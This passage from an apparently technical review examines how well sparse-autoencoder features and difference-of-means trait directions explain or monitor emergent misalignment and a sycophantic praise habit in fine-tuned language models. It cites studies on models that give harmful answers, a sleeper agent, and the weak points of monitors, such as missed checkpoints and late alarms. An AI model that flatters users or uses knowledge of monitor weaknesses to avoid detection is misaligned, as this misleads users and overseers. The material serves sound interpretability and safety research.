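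Steering against a feature gives weaker evidence that it causes a behaviour than ablating it does. Suppose the feature is active at 2 when the fine-tuned model writes a malicious answer. Ablation subtracts 2 and leaves nothing in that direction. Steering might subtract 6, leaving −4, and it subtracts the same amount on every token, including those where the feature was off. This could suppress malicious answers even if the feature did little to cause them. Steering also leaves the SAE's error in place, so it doesn't measure how much of the misalignment lies in that error.

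A single feature doesn't explain all of the changed behaviour. The fine-tuned models differed in the kinds of harm they produced, and none matched the profile produced by steering with one feature. Wang and colleagues add that the old features could be expected to fit because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that crosscoders might be necessary after longer training.

### Removing the features that shifted most

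Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, removed features instead of steering with them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on a separate mathematics test from 74.7% to 81.3%. In a layer 25 SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, the 100 features that shifted most, out of 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change. Accuracy fell rapidly as they set more of the most shifted features to zero, but stayed high when they zeroed random ones.

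The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly changes a small set of features tied to a specific ability. The test connects those features with mathematics, but it doesn't establish that they account for the 6.6 percentage points fine-tuning added to an ability the model already had. If zeroing them pushes accuracy well below 74.7%, they must also support the ability the model had before fine-tuning.

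Zeroing the same features in the model before and after fine-tuning would show whether they support mathematics in general or account for the gain from fine-tuning. If accuracy falls to 50% in both versions, the features support mathematics in general. If the original model stays near 74% and the fine-tuned one drops from 81% to 75%, they account for most of the gain. The paper doesn't specify which version it tested.

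Random features are also too weak a control. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given text, so zeroing a random set may remove almost nothing. A fairer control would zero features that are just as active on mathematics problems but changed little during fine-tuning.

Another experiment in the paper has a better control. Zhang and colleagues froze the model and trained only small linear layers that read 3,000 SAE features at each of five of the model's layers and add their output to the residual stream. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9% with features they expected fine-tuning to shift, and fell to 74.0% with random ones. Both versions had the same number of trainable parameters, so the chosen features were more useful for training than random ones, but the gain was only a third of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

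They had predicted these features without any fine-tuning, by putting worked solutions in the prompt and recording which features changed. On mathematics, 57 of the 100 features that changed most under this prompting were also among the 100 that fine-tuning shifted most. Across three models, a score based on the predicted features correlated at 0.77 to 0.81 with how much fine-tuning changed accuracy in other subjects.

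That correlation probably overstates how well the method would do on an arbitrary subject, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. The method also predicts only the size of a change, not its sign. After reinforcement learning, the predicted features overlapped less with the features that actually shifted, and the correlation was low. It became strong again when they used the features that had actually shifted, which someone with access to the fine-tuned model can measure directly.

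### Simpler directions can predict better

SAE features need to be compared with directions that take much less computation to find. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) derived one direction for each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they ran 30 questions with system prompts that encourage it and with prompts that discourage it, then took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. This difference-of-means method doesn't need an SAE dictionary.

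They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, saving checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along the seven directions, and used these shifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers. They fitted the predictor for each model on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 counted as dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the scored answers were misaligned. The table compares the seven traits, using the predictor that worked best for them, with some of the alternatives. AUROC is the chance that a dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a safe one.

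| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven principal components of the shift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The SAE did worse than the length of the shift alone. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for style traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits matters.

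This result counts against using SAE features wholesale as a monitor, but it is weaker evidence about what a carefully chosen feature could do. Nghiem and colleagues trained their SAEs on the original models and describe the SAE input as the average activation shift encoded through the SAE. If they encoded the difference vector itself, the comparison has the same flaw as Prasanth K's LoRA study. The predictor also had to learn which SAE features mattered from 156 calibration checkpoints per model, which came from only 12 training runs, whereas the trait directions already encoded that information. Wang and colleagues used steering to choose their features, and one feature was enough to separate their models.

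The trait monitor depends on someone having thought of the right traits, and on calibration data that contains misaligned models. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful-advice datasets and a dataset that encourages reckless sports, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour. Because the test is purely predictive, it doesn't show whether the seven directions cause any of the model's behaviour.

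For their best control, they trained each model separately on dangerous and benign answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. Benign training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen's 65% as far. Yet all the models trained on benign answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on dangerous answers. As with the padded prompts, how far the activations moved was a poor guide to how the behaviour had changed.

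### A test protocol for an adapted SAE

To test whether an adapted SAE accounts for the praise habit, we would first split the prompts into a selection set and a test set. With 65,536 features and 100 prompts, the best feature can correlate with the habit at about 0.4 by chance, so we can't evaluate a feature on the same prompts we used to select it.

We collect the fine-tuned model's answers to the prompts, both with and without the habitual praise. We should measure FVU, $q$ and the loss gap on this text, with separate figures for the tokens where the praise begins. Good scores would show only that the SAE describes the relevant activations. If the scores are good on average but poor on those tokens, the SAE needs more training on such text before its features are worth interpreting.

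We now splice the adapted SAE in at every token while the model writes its answers, and compute $R$. We run the same test with the base SAE and a retrained SAE. If $R$ is 0.40 for the base SAE, 0.65 for the adapted one and 0.90 for the retrained one, adaptation has achieved half the improvement that retraining did. We can compare a low-rank adapter with full fine-tuning of the SAE in the same way, and they might differ on $R$ even when their loss gaps are equal. A high $R$ would show that the features together carry what the later layers need to produce the habit, but not which features do so or whether anyone can interpret them.

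**Prediction on held-out prompts.** We choose a few features on the selection set, read their activations at the end of each test prompt, and predict whether the answer will open with praise. Always predicting praise would be right 90% of the time, so AUROC is a better measure than accuracy. Success would justify using the features to monitor similar prompts. To claim more, we would have to test them on a model fine-tuned with other data, as Nghiem and colleagues did.

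We can steer the base model with the chosen features to test whether their directions can produce praise, and ablate them in the fine-tuned model to test whether the habit depends on them. The ablation should subtract only what the features contribute and leave the SAE's error in place, so that any effect comes from the features. If fine-tuning raised praise from 5% to 90% and ablation lowers it to 30%, the features account for 60 of the 85 added points, or 71%. We also have to check that the answers are still coherent, since incoherent answers would also lower the praise rate. A null result is hard to interpret because other features may carry the same information, as they did in the sleeper agent studied with stage-wise diffing.

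**Controls.** Each of these repeats the prediction, steering or ablation with one thing changed:

| Control | What follows if it gives the same result |
|---|---|
| The unadapted SAE's features | This behaviour didn't require adaptation |
| Random features, equally active and equally strong | The effect comes from disturbing the model, whichever features we use |
| The difference-of-means direction for praise | The SAE isn't needed to detect or control the habit, though it may help to explain it |
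| The same ablation in the base model, on an ability it shares with the fine-tuned one | The features support something the model could already do |
| A model fine-tuned on the same prompts with neutral answers | The features respond to fine-tuning in general |

The first control needs the same number of features and the same selection procedure for the adapted and unadapted SAEs. In Galichin and colleagues' refusal test, 64 features from an unadapted SAE were enough to control the behaviour. An adapted SAE that needed only three features would still be an improvement.

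The difference-of-means direction is often the hardest control to beat, but its results are mixed. It worked very well for Nghiem and colleagues, but in Aleksandrov and colleagues' experiment the average shift was no better than a random vector. It also needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a behaviour that nobody has noticed. An SAE might reveal one if someone reads through the features that changed.

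The tests can also conflict. Suppose $R$ is 0.95 but ablating any small set of features has little effect on praise. The SAE then preserves the habit but spreads it over many features that each contribute a little. It is faithful enough to splice into the model, but it doesn't yet explain the habit, and adding a new feature for the habit would be a better next step than adjusting the old ones further.
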